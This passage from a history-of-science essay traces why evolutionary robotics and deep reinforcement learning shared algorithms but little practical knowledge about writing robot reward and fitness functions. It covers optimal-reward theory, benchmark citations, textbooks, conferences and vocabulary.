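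### Reward as a stand-in for fitness

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman combined evolution and learning in another way, which they called "evolutionary reinforcement learning". Their simulated creatures learned during their lives from an internal signal of good and bad, and evolution shaped the network that produced the signal.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto later turned this arrangement into a definition of a good reward. An animal's evolutionary success depends on its offspring, but it learns from things like the taste of food. Those rewards persist because animals that learned from them left more descendants. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) expresses the idea with a fitness function $F$ that scores an agent's whole history $h$, and a reward function $r$ that the agent learns from:

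$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\,\big|\,\text{the agent learns from } r\big]$$

The average covers all the environments the agent might face. The best reward function is thus the one that leads this particular learner to the highest fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function. In one of their simulations, an agent lived in a small grid world with two boxes. Its fitness depended on eating, but in one condition the boxes held no food for the first half of its life. The best reward function still rewarded it for opening boxes, so it had already learned how by the time food appeared.

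This is close to what reward designers do by hand when they try a term, train the robot and check how well it walks. It also fits the PyBullet results, in which evolution and PPO needed different survival bonuses to make the same robots travel far, as expected if the best reward depends on the learner. EvIL, which evolves a potential and scores it by how fast PPO learns, searches for $r^*$ within a narrow family of rewards.

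But the 2009 paper took its idea from natural evolution. It discusses where rewards come from in principle and doesn't show a roboticist how to weigh distance travelled against falling, so it connects the two fields' concepts more than their practical experience.

### Algorithms travelled further than advice

Reinforcement learning researchers have used evolutionary algorithms since the early days of deep learning for robots. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, by Yan Duan and colleagues, included the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES among the methods it compared in 2016. CMA-ES received the average return as its score, so it had to work with a reward written for reinforcement learning. By Milano and Nolfi's count, the policy-gradient method TRPO beat it on 11 of 12 control and walking tasks. They object that the comparison gave both methods the same number of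 simulated steps, although TRPO needs more computation per step.

Duan's team also warn that an untrained robot can get stuck standing still or diving forwards, a problem evolutionary roboticists knew well. They present this as their own observation and cite no one.

They do cite one evolutionary source for a task, a 1998 paper by Gomez and Miikkulainen. Some of their tests hide all velocities, so that the learner has to infer motion from a series of positions, and they list the paper among earlier work of this kind. Other tests add sensor noise and delay the actions, or change the robot's physical properties from one episode to the next. For changing the physical properties, they cite a 2003 paper by Szita and others. The tests resemble Jakobi's varied simulations from nearly twenty years earlier, but they were meant to see whether a learner could adapt, whereas Jakobi wanted controllers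 that would work on a real robot. The citation to Gomez and Miikkulainen shows that the team knew of an evolved controller for a similar problem, but nothing suggests that it influenced how they wrote rewards.

Citations in the other direction have also been mostly about algorithms. Milano and Nolfi tested PPO and the evolution strategy on a volleyball game that launches the ball in a random direction. Early in training, an agent's score depends mainly on luck, because the agent loses whenever the ball comes its way. PPO learned quickly, but the evolution strategy failed. Milano and Nolfi attribute the difference to PPO's advantage estimates, which filter out much of the luck.

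Milano and Nolfi found a partial substitute for evolution. Their evolution strategy tries perturbations in pairs, one the opposite of the other. They gave both members of each pair the same launches, so that any difference in score came from the policies. This significantly improved the results in a version of the game with balanced launches, where the ordinary evolution strategy already worked.

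Surveys of the combined methods have the same emphasis. *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* divides the work into evolution that helps reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning that helps evolution, and methods that optimise both together. *Reinforcement learning-assisted evolutionary algorithm* (2024) covers the second group, in which a learner might choose the mutation operator or adjust the algorithm's settings during a run. A designer who wants to know how to score a robot needs a different survey. *Neuroevolution*, a 2025 textbook by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, has a chapter on combining evolution with reinforcement learning, and Miikkulainen had evolved predators in stages in 1997.

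### Textbooks, conferences and vocabulary

Sutton and Barto explain at the start of their textbook why they leave out evolutionary methods. They argue that these methods waste information because they ignore which states an individual passed through and which actions it took. They allow that evolution can work well when good policies are easy to find, or when the learner can't sense everything that matters. Many reinforcement learning researchers learned the subject from this book, and it may well have led them to think they could skip the evolutionary literature.

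The textbook's exclusion of evolutionary methods is documented, but its effect on what anyone read is a guess. It didn't keep evolutionary algorithms out of reinforcement learning, as the 2016 benchmark shows. Barto, who co-wrote the textbook, also co-wrote the 2009 paper on reward and fitness. The textbook's argument is about how evolution searches, so it gives no reason to ignore what evolutionary roboticists had learned about scoring.

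Nelson and colleagues set reinforcement learning aside in much the same way. They considered methods such as Q-learning hard to apply to robots because these methods needed discrete states, and a robot's world doesn't divide neatly into them. The objection was fair for methods that used a table with one entry per state and action. Neural networks later removed the need for the table, but by then each field had its own habits.

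The two fields' separate conferences are easier to document. Evolutionary roboticists published at meetings on evolutionary computation, artificial life and adaptive behaviour. None of the 110 references in the 2009 survey comes from ICML or NeurIPS, the two main machine learning conferences of the time, while Jeon and colleagues' references on shaping include two ICML papers. But both lists contain several papers from ICRA, the large annual robotics conference, so researchers from the two fields had at least one meeting where they could have come across each other's work.

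The fields also use different words for similar things. Doncieux (2014), in slides based on the review he wrote with Mouret, distinguishes goal refiners from process helpers. A goal refiner, such as a penalty for sliding feet, adds a requirement and so changes which solution is best. A process helper makes the search more efficient without changing the best solution. Potential-based shaping in reinforcement learning has the same aim, but the corresponding term there is "policy invariance". Someone searching for either term would be unlikely to find work that uses the other.

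The two ideas differ, though. The review defines a process helper by the designer's intention, and a method that accidentally shifts the optimum still counts as long as nobody has clearly identified the shift. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem lets a designer check whether an added term is safe before running anything.

Some evidence from biology suggests that vocabulary matters. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) finds that biologists who simulate individual cells or animals form largely separate communities that use different terms. It suggests that these differences can make relevant work harder to find and so reinforce the separation, but it leaves the cause open because citation counts can't explain why communities form. The same caution applies to robotics, where the domain-randomization papers shared the term "reality gap" with evolutionary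 robotics but didn't cite that field's work.

### Where reward writers looked instead

Researchers who adopt a benchmark usually adopt its reward too, so they have little reason to read about reward design. The robots in the standard walking benchmarks came from optimal control. Duan's team trace Swimmer to a 1977 paper by the physicist Edward Purcell and Hopper to Murthy and Raibert's 1984 work on hopping machines. They do not mention the evolved walkers of the 1990s among the sources of their locomotion tasks.

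Inherited rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers in the table who write their own don't cite evolutionary robotics more often. Jeon and colleagues describe their hints about posture, height and leg symmetry as common costs in work on humanoid locomotion, and cite three papers, two of which use optimal control to plan movements. Control engineers had long written costs for legged robots in a form that a reinforcement learner could use almost directly after a change of sign. Borrowing from control is the best-documented explanation, because the citations show which literature reward writers used, but it doesn't explain why they didn't also use evolutionary robotics.

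Perhaps reinforcement learning researchers seldom cited evolutionary robotics because its results were too modest. In 2009, Nelson and colleagues called it "somewhat on the fringes of autonomous robotics research". The most complex evolved behaviours consisted of three or four coordinated parts, and nobody had shown that the methods would extend to complex tasks in general. A reinforcement learning researcher who looked at the field then might reasonably have concluded that it couldn't help with a humanoid. But there is no direct evidence that any of them reasoned this way, and they do cite their own older work on small problems. Roboticists still cite the simulated bicycle of 1998, for example, as a warning about rewards.

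Researchers in the two fields also wanted different things from a score. Nelson and colleagues thought it a real advance to evolve a familiar behaviour with less prior knowledge in the fitness function, but not to halve the computing time. By that standard, a quadruped reward with a dozen weighted terms is a step backwards. But designers of real legged robots needed a machine that walked without wearing out its motors, and were willing to specify as much of the gait as that took. Much of the advice in the 2009 survey is to put less into the score, which is of limited use to someone choosing a penalty to stop a robot from dragging its feet. This difference in aims probably mattered more than modest results did, but that is a judgement from reading the two literatures, and no researcher in the table gives it as a reason.

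### Theorems, code and people

Most of what crossed between the fields had a precise form. CMA-ES is an algorithm that anyone can run, rank-based fitness shaping is a formula that takes one line of code, and potential-based shaping comes with a theorem. Code is especially likely to be cited. Jeon and colleagues, for example, trained their humanoid with software that Rudin's team had released, and they cited Rudin's paper. Advice about fitness functions was mostly scattered through surveys, accounts of individual experiments and stories that researchers told each other. Milano and Nolfi put that kind of experience into a form that other researchers could install when they released their modified PyBullet rewards as ready-made versions of the tasks.

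Jakobi's work counts against this explanation. He described his method in definite steps and it worked on real robots, but the domain-randomization papers didn't cite it. Anecdotes can also spread widely, as the boat race did. Stating an idea precisely probably helps it spread, but a few cases chosen with hindsight can't show how much.

Evolutionary researchers usually brought the evolutionary ideas about exploration and training conditions that reached deep reinforcement learning with full credit, as with POET and Go-Explore. Their papers used benchmarks and comparison methods that reinforcement learning researchers already knew. Rudin's team cited POET but had not worked on it.
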